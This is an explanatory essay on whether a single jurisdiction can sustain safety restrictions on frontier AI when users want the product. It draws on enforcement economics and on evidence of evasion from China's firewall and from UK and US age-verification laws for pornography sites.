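# Consumer demand as a limit on one country's AI safety restrictions

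## Technology restrictions, the ways around them, and the argument about AI

A technology restriction is a rule that limits who may sell, obtain or use a product. Governments have restricted websites, phone apps, cryptocurrencies, imported electronics and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A restriction is unilateral when one jurisdiction (a country, a bloc like the European Union, or sometimes a single US state) imposes it while others leave the product on sale. People living under the rule generally know that the product is still sold elsewhere.

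Safety is only one motive for such rules. In AI, it mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Some people fear that these models could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into important computer systems, or that people could lose control of them. A government that restricts the models for those reasons wants to protect everybody, including people who have never used one. Such a rule is harder to judge than one about unsafe toasters, where the buyer is usually the person at risk.

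Politicians disagree about whether one country can restrict AI alone. On 6 December 2026 the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a UK law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He said that no single country could pass such a law, and that Britain might lose access to the best models if it tried (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Liam Byrne, an MP from Reynolds's party, disagreed and said that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

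### What a restriction on frontier AI can forbid

The most obvious target for restrictions is the release of models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in the US Congress around the start of December 2026, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rival proposals and finds that all three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Lawmakers must also choose how dangerous a model has to be before the government can block it. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft bill that sets this threshold very high. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a model would have to pose an imminent threat of more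 than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people.

The United States already does some of this informally. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a government review window before release, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described as voluntary in form. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI …* (Conner, 2026) was treating the administration's practice as de facto licensing under an unpublished framework.

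A government can also act on a model that is already on sale. *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A government can instead leave the model on sale and limit how people use it. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, suggests controls over which requests a model will run, at what scale, and for whom.

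Limits on who can use a model may be the narrowest kind of restriction on paper. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Companies also limit users without a government order. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that a developer's own safety policy may reserve a model for verified users once the model passes a certain level of capability.

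All of these limit deployment, or who can use a model that exists or soon will. The developer can still train better models and, unless the rule also covers internal use, use them inside the company. Other limits apply to development and restrict training and research, as the proposed Ban Superintelligence Act would. Under that bill, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Some bills limit both deployment and development. The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of their three, would let the Commerce Secretary block a release and let a government testing body require companies to stay within bounds on how fast their models' capabilities grow.

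People miss products they have recently used, but very few miss one that nobody has built. A development limit therefore gives domestic users little to smuggle in unless a developer abroad builds the restricted model. If one does, users are in the same position as under a deployment limit, because the model exists but they cannot legally or easily get it. So the argument from consumer demand applies directly to deployment limits, and to development limits only through foreign products.

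### Hosted and open-weight models

A trained model consists of a very large file of numbers (its weights) and some software to run it. A government's options for controlling the model depend a good deal on who holds the file.

A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app, or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The provider can watch how people use it, update its filters, ban a customer or, as Zhang points out, shut the system down. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, modify it and pass it on, and nobody can recall those copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts from more than 30 countries, sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

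When a model is hosted, a government can send its order to the company that provides it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, draws the strong conclusion that an administrative order can remove a hosted frontier model at any time, without notice and usually without any remedy in the customer's contract. But this power belongs mainly to the government that has authority over the provider. A country that only buys the service has less power, though it can still forbid the service's sale at home and fine a provider that does business there. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, mapped twenty ways of governing models while they run and found that a domestic regulator's tools bind cooperative providers on its territory. They don't reach a foreign provider that does not sell there, or a powerful operator, such as another state, that runs a model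 on its own machines.

Once an open-weight model has been downloaded, a government can no longer restrict it through the company that released it. The government can still put pressure on the sites that host the file or on the people who run it, who may number in the millions. This is one reason why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of these models as a shared international interest. US policymakers have nonetheless considered acting alone, with measures that could in effect ban access to Chinese open models. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls this idea imprudent.

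This matters largely because open-weight models are good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks, so a user who loses the newest hosted model can fall back on something roughly as good as last year's best. However, the largest open models need hardware that few households own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes how people in places without specialised chips usually download smaller versions that fit ordinary machines, but these are weaker. Those who want the full-size model will mostly rent it from a hosting company, which may be within some regulator's reach.

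Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards. Users can remove safety training from them far more easily than from hosted models, and no one monitors the requests. A restriction that pushes people from a monitored service to a downloaded model may leave them with a slightly less capable tool and no supervision.

### Four responses to a restriction

Suppose a town bans the sale and use of fireworks.

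Suppose a town bans firework rockets. One resident keeps a box of them in the garage and sets them off at midnight anyway. This is evasion, which means continuing to use the restricted product by getting around the restriction. The family next door buys sparklers, which the ban does not mention. This is substitution, a switch to a different product that the restriction does not cover. The local shop stops selling rockets, and a man with a van starts selling the same ones just outside the town. This is displacement, in which the trade continues through other sellers, places or channels. Finally, many residents miss the New Year display, complain loudly, and elect a council that lifts the ban, which is political repeal.

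In practice the categories overlap. A resident who buys a rocket from the van and fires it at home is evading the ban, while the sale is an instance of displacement. Analysts use "leakage" for the share of expected use that continues through evasion or displacement. Leakage doesn't include sparklers, so the figure can mislead in either direction. If sparklers are nearly harmless, the ban worked even though people kept celebrating. If they burn down as many sheds as rockets did, the ban achieved nothing, despite everyone obeying it. The AI equivalent of these harmful sparklers would be another company's model that falls outside the rule but can do the same dangerous things.

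The council also needs a different answer to each response. It can police garages, or add sparklers to the list. Stopping the van is harder because the council needs the next town's help. Enforcement either does nothing to prevent repeal or makes it more likely, so the council has to persuade people that the ban is worth keeping.

Some residents don't try to get around the restrictions, and the argument about AI depends heavily on how many people are like them.

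### The argument in five premises

The case that one jurisdiction cannot hold a safety restriction on frontier AI by itself can be set out like this:

1. People want frontier AI enough to bear the extra price of getting it.
2. Routes to it, or to a close substitute, stay open.
3. The state cannot close them at an acceptable cost.
4. The use that continues defeats the safety purpose.
5. Unserved demand becomes pressure to repeal.

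Therefore a unilateral restriction will not last.

"Price" in the first premise means the effective price, which includes money, effort, the risk of punishment and any loss of quality.

Gomes takes a position near the middle of this argument. He thinks it unlikely that any single jurisdiction can contain open-weight models. If the state offers no governed alternative, he expects severe restriction to push demand into informal channels and towards providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. Blunter versions of the argument leave out that condition. Where people can get subsidised access to a monitored service, he expects more use to remain auditable. He still wants controls, built into the chips and backed by an international body with a role something like the International Atomic Energy Agency's in nuclear technology.

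Premises 1, 2 and 5 are empirical claims about how much trouble people will take to keep a product, which ways around a restriction remain, and whether frustrated users become a political force. Researchers could in principle measure all of these, although the answers will vary by country and year.

Premise 3 is partly a question of fact and partly one of values. A state can often close a route if it will search enough phones and block enough of the internet, but whether the burden is acceptable is a judgement about what a society will put up with. The evidence on the factual part is mixed. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, argues that national digital walls are easy to evade and also harmful, since they disrupt trade, reduce competition and give governments more control over speech. The walls he discusses are mostly meant to keep data from leaving, so his argument applies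 only loosely to AI models. Chatham House assumes that people will circumvent any single point of control, but holds that getting past limits on training, use and customers' identities all at once is significantly harder. It adds that such layers only work among allies who share them, so they would not help a country acting alone.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on the restriction's purpose as well as on how much use continues and who the users are. Two rules may have the same leakage, but if one is meant to keep a model away from a handful of would-be poisoners and the other to slow the general spread of a technology, one can fail while the other succeeds. A government may also want only a delay, to give its hospitals or software firms time to prepare. In that case, "will not last" is hardly an objection if the rule lasts long enough.

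The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. If people do not care enough about the restriction, they will accept it. If the ways around it close, or the state can close them with little effort or expense, users will have no alternative. If the use that continues despite the rule does little harm, the government has a good reason to keep the rule despite complaints. And if nobody organises against the rule, it can stay on the books for decades, though perhaps widely ignored. Even if a premise is false, a restriction might still collapse for another reason, such as a new government disliking it.

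The second and fifth premises are also in some tension. People who have found a comfortable way around a ban have less reason to campaign against it. Easy evasion therefore weakens both the ban's safety effect and the political pressure against it, while a ban that is hard to evade strengthens both. The two premises can both hold if they involve different people, such as technically confident people who evade the ban and a larger public who go without and are annoyed. But that is an additional claim that needs its own evidence.

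People often confuse this argument with other arguments against acting alone. Reynolds worried that companies might keep their best models out of a country with strict rules, whatever its consumers do. Another worry is that rival states will race ahead. ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on building superintelligence, but its *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* still opposes a US ban on new data centres as a step of "unilateral disarmament". Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, has carried a reply to the more general form of this worry. It cites China's binding AI rules, in place since 2021, and its requirement that any public-facing service pass a security assessment before launch. That reply addresses whether states will race, but not whether consumers will look for ways to keep using restricted chatbots.

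A unilateral rule can also spread beyond the country that made it. *AI regulation*, an article on competition between regulators, lists four arrangements that could emerge when countries' rules differ: many local regimes, international harmonisation, fragmentation, and one jurisdiction's rule prevailing over the rest. The last is usually called the Brussels effect, because some companies apply EU standards worldwide to avoid the inconvenience of running two versions of a product. If that happened with a frontier AI rule, the second premise would weaken, because the foreign versions that users had hoped to reach would come under the same limits.

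## How a restriction changes the price of getting a product

A restriction rarely makes a product impossible to get, but it nearly always makes it more expensive. Money is often the smaller part of the increase. Someone whose government has blocked a chatbot might pay $6 a month for a VPN (a virtual private network, a service that makes a user appear to be in another place), lose an evening to setting it up, put up with slower replies, and run a small risk of a fine or a closed account. The effective price counts all of this, and a user will evade the restriction when

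extra value > money + effort + expected penalty + loss of quality.

Extra value is what the user would have paid each month on top of the list price. A person who pays $20 a month for a subscription and would have paid $50 gets $30 of extra value. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it, so if one evader in 200 receives a $200 fine each month, the fine counts as $1 a month. Nervous people will count it as more, and people who haven't heard of the fine will count it as nothing.

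Effort is hard to account for because most of it comes at the start. An evening of setup matters little to somebody who will use the product for two more years, but a lot to somebody who expects the ban to end next week. A person who already has a VPN for watching foreign television has almost no setup to do.

### Leakage and substitution in numbers

Everyone who would have used the product ends up still using it (leakage), switching to something else (substitution), or going without. Leakage and substitution are shares of the use expected without the restriction, not the use on the day it began. Suppose a chatbot has a million users when a ban starts and would have had two million a year later. If a million people are using it despite the ban by then, leakage is 50%, even though the number of users hasn't fallen.

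Suppose a product has ten million users, all of whom value it above its list price. The extra value averages $20 a month and follows an exponential distribution, in which many people care a little and a few care a great deal. The share of users whose extra value is above T dollars a month is then exp(−T/20). If evading the restriction costs $12 a month, the share is exp(−0.6), or 55%, so about 5.5 million people keep using the product and 4.5 million give it up. If evasion costs $40 a month, only 14% keep using it.

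A free substitute makes evading the restriction worthwhile for fewer users. If the substitute gives every user 60% of the original's extra value, evading gains them only the other 40%. At a cost of $12, evading is then worthwhile only for users for whom the original's extra value is above $30, since 40% of $30 is $12. They make up 22% of users, and the other 78% switch to the substitute.

| Monthly cost of evasion | Free substitute | Evade | Switch | Go without |
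|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | No | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| $40 | No | 14% | 0% | 86% |
| $12 | Yes | 22% | 78% | 0% |
| $40 | Yes | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on how people's valuations of the product are distributed. If all ten million people valued it at $20 above its price, everybody would evade the restriction if doing so cost $12, and nobody would if it cost $40.

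The substitute reduces evasion at a given cost and also makes the remaining evaders easier to deter. Raising the cost from $12 to $40 cuts the number of evaders to about a quarter without the substitute and to about a thirtieth with it. Open-weight models are the closest thing to such a substitute for a hosted chatbot.

Counting users can make a restriction look more effective than it is, because the people who evade it are the ones who value the product most. At $12 with no substitute, the 55% who keep using the product account for 88% of the extra value. If people use a product roughly in proportion to how much they value it, a ban that stops 45% of users reduces use by only about an eighth.

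### What enforcement costs

A government can raise the cost of evasion, treated as fixed so far, by spending more on enforcement. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked out when this is likely to be worth the expense. Their main example is illegal drugs, but they meant the analysis to cover any good or service whose production a government bans.

In their model, sellers compete, and the price of the good equals the cost of supplying it, including the cost of seized shipments and prison terms. Users also bear inconvenience and perhaps punishment of their own. Adding these to the price gives the "full price", which is much the same as the effective price. When the police catch more sellers, the full price rises, and the result depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity people buy falls when the price rises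 by 1%. Demand is inelastic if this figure is below one and elastic if it is above one.

Estimates of the price elasticity of demand for drugs centre on about one-half, though Becker and colleagues warn that none of them is reliable. At that elasticity, policing that raises the price by 10% reduces consumption by about 5% and increases total spending on drugs by about 5%. Competing sellers make no profit on average, so the extra money goes on production, smuggling and hiding. The policing therefore reduces drug use but draws more resources into the drug trade. If the elasticity were two, the same price rise would cut consumption by about 20% and spending by about 10%, and the trade would shrink.

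The government's own costs follow a similar pattern. They depend partly on the amount of illegal trade, because the police have to find the sellers and the courts have to put them on trial and imprison them. When demand is elastic, every tightening removes a lot of trade and leaves less to police, so the next step may even save money. When demand is inelastic, the police have to pursue almost as many people as before and put more effort into each case.

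The example of the ten million users shows both kinds of demand, if elasticity refers to the cost of evasion alone. At $12 with no substitute, a 1% rise in that cost reduces the number of evaders by 0.6%. The evaders bear about $66 million a month in evasion costs. If the government pushes the cost up to $20 each, the total rises to $74 million. Beyond that it falls, reaching $54 million at $40. With the free substitute, a 1% rise at $12 reduces the number of evaders by 1.5%, so the total falls from the start. A government that wants cheap enforcement should therefore care a good deal about whether people have a substitute.

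Becker and colleagues also conclude that if demand is inelastic and further use of the product benefits society on balance, the best amount of enforcement is none, even if it costs nothing. Enforcement would reduce beneficial consumption and increase the resources that go into supplying the rest. With an elasticity of one-half, enforcement makes sense only if the harm each extra unit does to other people is more than twice its value to the user.

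For a chatbot that costs $25 a month, this means more than $50 of expected harm per user per month. Over ten million users, that comes to $6 billion a year, which is also the expected cost of a 1% yearly chance of a $600 billion disaster. Whether that much harm seems plausible depends on whether the reader thinks frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. The calculation uses an elasticity for drugs, so it gives only a rough idea of how large the harm would have to be.

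Hosted AI is easier to control than cocaine in that a hosted model usually has only one supplier, while cocaine has many. The drug-market model fits AI better once the provider is in another country or resellers take over the trade. According to Becker and colleagues, most legal alcohol producers left the business during US Prohibition, and firms better at evading and bribing the police replaced them.

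When demand is inelastic, Becker and colleagues prefer a tax to a ban. Sellers who can trade legally by paying the tax will go underground only if that is cheaper, so the police only have to keep the illegal route more expensive than the legal one. An AI version might be a licensed service with identity checks and monitoring, similar to what Gomes proposes. Users would then weigh the trouble of evasion against the nuisance of the checks, rather than against losing the whole product. Becker and colleagues also see a case for persuading people not to want a product, because the benefit of doing so doesn't depend on the elasticity of demand.

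### Who bothers to evade

China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites. In 2015, tools for getting past it were free or cost up to $25 a month, and no Chinese law explicitly dealt with their use. Yet only about 3% of the country's internet users regularly bought one.

*The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) reports an experiment that tested whether cost was what kept people from using censorship-evasion tools. The researchers recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and set aside the 331 who already used such a tool. They gave about two-thirds of the others a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. They could then see which foreign websites the students visited.

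Only 55% of the students who received the tool alone activated it, despite repeated reminders. The researchers also gave some students an account with a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week, so students were not simply ignoring free offers. Students who actively used the tool spent their time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

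The researchers also encouraged about two-thirds of the students to read blocked news sites, including some who had no tool and served as a comparison. For the first two months they sent newsletters about the sites, which had almost no effect on what the students read. For the next two months, Chen and Yang paid $2.50 for each correct answer on news quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Among students who had activated the tool, reading of that site rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, more than 40 percent of the 12.9 minutes that paying American subscribers averaged.

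The students were still reading when the experiment ended, a year after the payments stopped. About 23% of those who had received both the tool and the encouragement paid to renew their subscription, at a discounted $4.50 a month. Fear of the government doesn't explain the earlier lack of interest very well, because a few dollars would hardly have overcome that fear. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated what foreign news was worth to them and learned its value by reading it, though they cannot rule out that the students just formed a habit. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang adds that these students had grown up with a blocked internet, which may have kept their demand low.

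Some students who never read the news still valued the free tool. Nearly 21% of those who received it without encouragement planned to renew, presumably for the search engine and the entertainment. The experiment therefore shows low demand for one kind of blocked content, not for blocked content in general.

A year before the experiment began, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, which people were already using. The block came on 29 September 2014, a few days into large protests in Hong Kong. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, Hobbs and Roberts (2018) counted the people who posted to Instagram with a location tag in mainland China, since anyone who still did so after the block must have been getting past the firewall. The daily average in their sample fell from 6,368 people to 3,376, so 53% kept posting.

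Many of these people seem to have learned how to cross the firewall on the day of the block. VPN Express, an iPhone app, rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded app in China to the sixth. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that 8 to 16 million people crossed the firewall to keep using Instagram, though this relies on rough guesses about how many users tag their posts. Before the block, users who stayed had received substantially more likes and comments than those who left, as one would expect if the people who value a product most are the ones who evade the block.

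The 53% is close to the 55% in the worked example only by coincidence, because nobody measured how much Instagram was worth to its users. The figure also covers only the first month. The government began to disrupt VPNs that November, and some of the new evaders may well have given up.

The block had a side effect that Hobbs and Roberts call the gateway effect. People who had set up a VPN to reach Instagram could also use it to reach other blocked sites, so banning one popular product made the others easier to get. On the day of the block, new Twitter sign-ups from mainland China rose by more than 600%. The newcomers mostly followed entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. If a country blocked a popular chatbot, it might similarly teach many people to get round its other rules.

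Hobbs and Roberts expect this kind of evasion when a block suddenly interrupts a habit, the product is hard to replace, and the risk of punishment is low. They find a similar pattern in US Prohibition, citing an estimate that Americans drank 60% to 70% as much alcohol during the ban as before it.

The two Chinese studies suggest that whether people already use and value a product matters more than whether they have a way to get it. The students had free, easy access to foreign news and didn't use it, while about half of the Instagram users found their own way to reach Instagram. This comparison is loose because the studies looked at different people and different products, and many people would miss Instagram more than the news even if they had used both for years. The Beijing experiment provides better evidence, because the same tool gave students access to the same newspaper. Those who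 had been paid to read it for two months kept reading it, while the others never started.

This makes the timing of an AI restriction important. If a government blocks a model before its release, as the MONITOR Act would allow, most potential users will be like the Beijing students, who had never tried what was blocked. If it withdraws a model after people have used it daily for a year, they will be more like the Instagram users. The advantage of acting early is smaller if people know the previous version well or can watch users in other countries enjoy the new one.

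### Small obstacles

About half of the Instagram users did give up, even though a VPN was cheap and the government didn't punish people for using one. Roberts, one of the study's two researchers, had already offered an explanation in her doctoral thesis, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014). She uses the word friction for small obstacles to reaching information, such as a page that loads slowly or a search that sometimes fails. These obstacles don't forbid anything, but most people aren't determined enough to get past them.

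Roberts's main example is Google. In 2010 the company stopped censoring its search results in China, and the government responded by slowing its services. Only about a quarter of requests to Gmail and Google's social network got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25% in 2010 to 3% in 2013. Many of the young people Roberts interviewed did not know that the government was responsible for the delays, and most of those who had used Gmail had moved to a Chinese service. None of the students she spoke to that summer had downloaded a VPN to keep using Google. Most of the people who stayed with Google knew the cause of the delays and put up with them as a protest.

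Friction probably wasn't the only cause, since some observers thought that Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine, was already beating Google. But a strong competitor also makes friction more effective. If a substitute gives the ten million users in the earlier example 95% of the extra value, an obstacle that costs them $3 a month would drive away all but the 5% whose extra value is above $60 a month.

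Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, a summary of a 2020 talk, compares friction to a tax on information. According to Roberts's data, VPN users in China are mostly 35 or younger and tend to have degrees, speak English and follow international politics. The group becomes much broader in a crisis. VPN downloads spiked after a chemical explosion in the city of Tianjin in 2015, when people were desperate for news. Her later review article, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), identifies three things people need to withstand censorship: awareness of it, a reason to look for the information, and the resources to get round the block.

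A democracy that restricts AI for safety reasons can copy only some of this. Friction works best when people don't notice it or blame it on a bad connection. A democratic government passes its laws in public, with a start date and news coverage, so users will know what they have lost and when. In this respect, the restriction would be more like the Instagram block than the slow decline of Google.

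The government can still openly make a product harder to get. It could require identity checks, keep the product out of app stores, or forbid companies to advertise it. In the worked example, the 45% who give up when evasion costs $12 valued the product at only about $5 a month above its price, and these obstacles would deter many of them. The obstacles would have much less effect on somebody who wants a particular model for a specific purpose, and a safety rule may exist because of such people.

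## Blocked websites and the use of VPNs

Some of the best measurements of evasion come from pornography sites. Since 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required sites that host users' pornographic videos to check that visitors are at least 18. Asking visitors to tick a box is not enough. Most sites use software to estimate visitors' age from their face or ask for a photo of an identity document, and some accept an email address or a credit card. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine sites that ignore the rule. Many other countries have no such law, so a British visitor who uses a VPN to appear to be in one of them may never see a check.

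An adult can still use these sites legally, whereas the Chinese users who lost Instagram had no legal way to keep it. The age check is free and quick, but many people object to giving up their privacy. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) includes a survey of people who stopped using online pornography because they worried about proving their age, and 76% of them did not want to share personal information with such sites. The worry has some basis, since a breach at a contractor that reviewed age appeals for Discord, a chat service, may have exposed the identity photos of about 70,000 users.

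### How many people turned to VPNs

Ofcom first estimated that about 650,000 people a day used VPN apps in Britain before the age checks began. According to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* (2025), that number passed 1.4 million in mid-August and fell to around 900,000 in November.

Subtracting the 650,000 leaves at least 750,000 extra daily users in August and about 250,000 in November. The number of extra users fell by two-thirds in roughly three months, or by half every eight weeks. At that rate, fewer than 50,000 would have been left by May 2026. On these figures, the checks caused a brief rise in VPN use that had mostly ended within a year.

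Ofcom has since replaced these figures with data from a different supplier, Similarweb. Its July 2026 report gives 1.2 million daily users before the checks and 2.2 million since, an increase of about a million that has not faded. The earlier figures implied that most of the new users soon lost interest, but the new ones suggest that they formed a lasting habit.

It is hard to say why the two series differ so much. In reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom named Apptopia as the first supplier but withheld the company's data sources and method to protect commercial interests. Ofcom describes the newer series as consistent with the other data in its report, some of which comes from the same supplier. The newer figures reflect Ofcom's current view and are the better ones to use, but outsiders can't check either set.

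Both series count users of VPN apps, and the newer one covers only phones and tablets. They miss VPNs on computers and on home Wi-Fi, which may be common. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, found that 40% of children who had used a VPN did so on a laptop. A quarter of the parents reported a VPN in the household, and about a third of those had set it up on the Wi-Fi for every device. A daily count also understates how many people use a VPN occasionally.

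The counts are too high in another way, because they include everyone who opens a VPN app for work, for privacy or to watch foreign television. Some people may have installed one after the news made them nervous about identity checks in general. The data do not show anyone's age or purpose.

### Why visits and VPN use don't measure leakage

While VPN use rose, visits to the big pornography sites fell. Between July and August 2025, Pornhub lost 31% of its British visitors, xHamster 28% and XVideos 24%. Compared with August 2024, Pornhub's fall was only 13%, from 11.3 million visitors to 9.8 million. Ofcom added up daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites and found that the total had dropped by roughly a third since the checks began.

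Visits fell by a third, but the number of users may have fallen by less. The total counts a person once for each site they visit, so someone who used three sites and now proves their age to only one lowers it by two, even if they watch as much as before. The data also leave out people who switched on a VPN before they started browsing. Other people did cut down. In a survey of adults by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, 47% said they had watched less since the checks began. Some of the missing visitors must also be children, whom the rule was meant to keep out.

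Measuring leakage requires knowing where the missing visitors went. Suppose a site had 100 visitors and now has 70. If the other 30 all use VPNs, 30% of use has leaked, but if they have all stopped visiting, none has. A count of VPN users doesn't answer this, because it doesn't show which of the new users visit the site. The 70 who stayed and proved their age are not leakage, since they did what the law asked. This group is large in Britain, where the 32 services that Ofcom examined completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

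Another difficulty is that a site that obeys the law loses visitors, some of them to competitors that don't. Ofcom compared 58 pornography sites whose position on age checks was clear and had not changed. Visits to sites with checks fell sharply, while visits to those without stayed about level overall. Ten of the 17 sites without checks gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. For a free site, the lost advertising revenue is a much bigger deterrent than the checks themselves, which cost a median of about 6 pence each for the services Ofcom studied.

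By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks, including all of the top ten, and another ten blocked British visitors. But the number with checks has fallen since January, because sites without them have climbed into the top 100. Of the 200 or so leading sites, around 90% of the busiest have checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of the less-visited.

Ofcom has fined the operators of 24 sites a total of about £4.4 million. It has opened investigations covering 88 sites, and 73% of those then added checks or blocked British users. But Ofcom estimates that about 20,000 pornography sites with British visitors are likely to fall under the law.

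### Measuring evasion in the United States

Similar laws have been taking effect in American states since Louisiana's did in January 2023, and 25 states now have one. The laws started at different times, so researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, estimated the effect of state age-verification laws using Google Trends, which reports how often people in each state search for a term. They used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without a law by taking a weighted average of several states that had none. The weights are chosen so that the average closely matches the state under study before its law began, and any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. The researchers published their plan in advance and repeated the analysis under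 many reasonable sets of assumptions to check that the result did not depend on any one of them.

Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main site that obeyed them had fallen by 51%. Searches for a large site that ignored them had risen by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. Lang and colleagues think total consumption probably fell too.

These percentages have different bases, so they can't be subtracted from one another. If the site that ignored the laws had started with half as many searches as the other, its 48% gain would replace just under half of the loss. The VPN figure is even harder to convert into VPN use, because a person may search for a VPN once and then use it for years. Google also estimates people's locations from their internet addresses, so someone in Texas who is already using a VPN may be counted in another state.

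*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) avoids most of these problems by using records from about 550,000 American computers, phones and tablets between 2022 and 2024. The owners had installed software from Comscore, a company that measures web audiences. The software logs which sites a device visits and for how long, even through a VPN, and Comscore knows roughly where the owner lives.

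Pornhub, the largest site, responded to the laws by blocking everyone in most of the affected states, including adults willing to show identification. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, kept operating there without any checks. Their parent company is Czech, and it was unclear whether a state could sue a foreign company. Brown and colleagues compared devices in each state where Pornhub shut down with devices in states where it had not, from 16 weeks before the shutdown to eight weeks after.

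They then divided up the time people had been spending on the 25 most-used adult sites, which averaged 4.68 minutes per device per week. The average is small because most devices never visited such a site.

| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Share of all time | Share of time on sites that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already on sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | 49% | – |
| Stayed on restricted sites, mostly by VPN | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
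| Moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

Leakage from the sites that obeyed was therefore about 80%, made up of 59% evasion and 21% displacement. Brown and colleagues call the displacement substitution, but the laws covered the other sites too, and those sites offered the same product. If the sites that never obeyed are included, about 90% of the original time continued. Just over half of that time was spent on sites that had ignored the laws from the start, where visitors didn't need a workaround.

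Pornhub's figures alone would have greatly overstated the fall in time spent on adult sites. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, close to the 51% fall in searches that Lang and colleagues found, but time on XVideos rose by about a third, and time on all adult sites together fell by only 8%.

Brown and colleagues inferred the evasion figure from the time people in the affected states still spent on blocked sites, concluding that most of these people were using VPNs. A little of that time may have been spent reading the notice that the site was closed, but the time should then have fallen as people learned about the block, and it didn't. Comscore's records leave out private browsing windows, and 87% of the devices were computers, although most people watch pornography on phones. The estimates stop two months after each shutdown, so they can't show whether people later tired of using a VPN.

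Britain may well have less leakage than this. Its adults can legally use the largest sites, like the licensed buyers in Becker, Murphy and Grossman's argument for a tax over a ban, and the top ten sites all check ages. But in February 2026 Pornhub stopped accepting new British users, which moved Britain somewhat closer to the American case.

The American laws also had effects in states without them. Georgia Tech researchers found age-check software on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas, which have such laws. They also found it on more than 500 in New York, which has no such law, and most of those seemed to be sites that other states' laws covered. Even so, the researchers judged that few self-described adult sites were complying.

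### Children

The laws are meant to protect children, but the American data include only adults, so Brown and colleagues looked for indirect evidence about minors. People aged 18 to 24 cut their time on adult sites less than people aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. But on home computers, time fell further in households with children than in those without. The laws did little for teenagers if they behave like slightly older people, but more if they browse on the family computer. The researchers call the evidence inconclusive.

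Britain has better evidence about children. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14, each for 28 days. About 8% visited a pornography site. Half of these visited only sites with age checks. Of all the visits, 87% lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children left when they met an age check. The other half, 4% of the whole group, reached sites with open pornographic content.

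Five children who visited such sites had also taken part in an earlier round of tracking, before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. But four of the five visited more sites than before, and one 14-year-old boy who had used only Pornhub later visited 25 sites. Five children are far too few to calculate a meaningful percentage, but their visits show how a check can work on one site and still fail across the market.

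Children seem to get around the rule mainly by finding a site without checks, and search engines make that easy. Of the children who visited pornography sites, 62% had come straight from a search engine at least once. When Ofcom ran general searches for pornography on Google in May 2026, a third of the first-page results led to sites with neither checks nor a block on British visitors.

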